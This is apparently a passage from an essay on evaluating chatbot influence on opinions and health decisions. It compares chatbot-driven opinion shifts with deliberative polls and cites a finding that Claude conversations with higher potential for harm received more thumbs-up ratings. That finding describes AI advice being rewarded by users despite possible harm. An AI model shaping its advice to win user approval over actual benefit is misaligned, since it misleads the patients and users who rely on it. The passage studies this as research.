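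Many health decisions have no single right answer. For example, whether to accept a drug's side effects for a small chance of a longer life depends on what a patient values. Hewitt and colleagues faced the same problem with policy opinions, so they used deliberative polls as their standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens receive balanced information, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. Across 65 proposals, chatbot conversations tended to shift average opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbots did not.

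A medical version could compare how patients' choices shift after a chatbot conversation with how they shift after a balanced discussion with clinicians and other patients. A difference would be a reason to read the conversations, but it wouldn't prove harm. A chatbot might sometimes give people useful information that the discussion left out, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge about their own standard.

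User approval cannot establish whether a chatbot's influence was harmful. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Users gave these ratings before they could know how the advice would turn out, so a company that wants to know whether its chatbot helped has to ask them again later.
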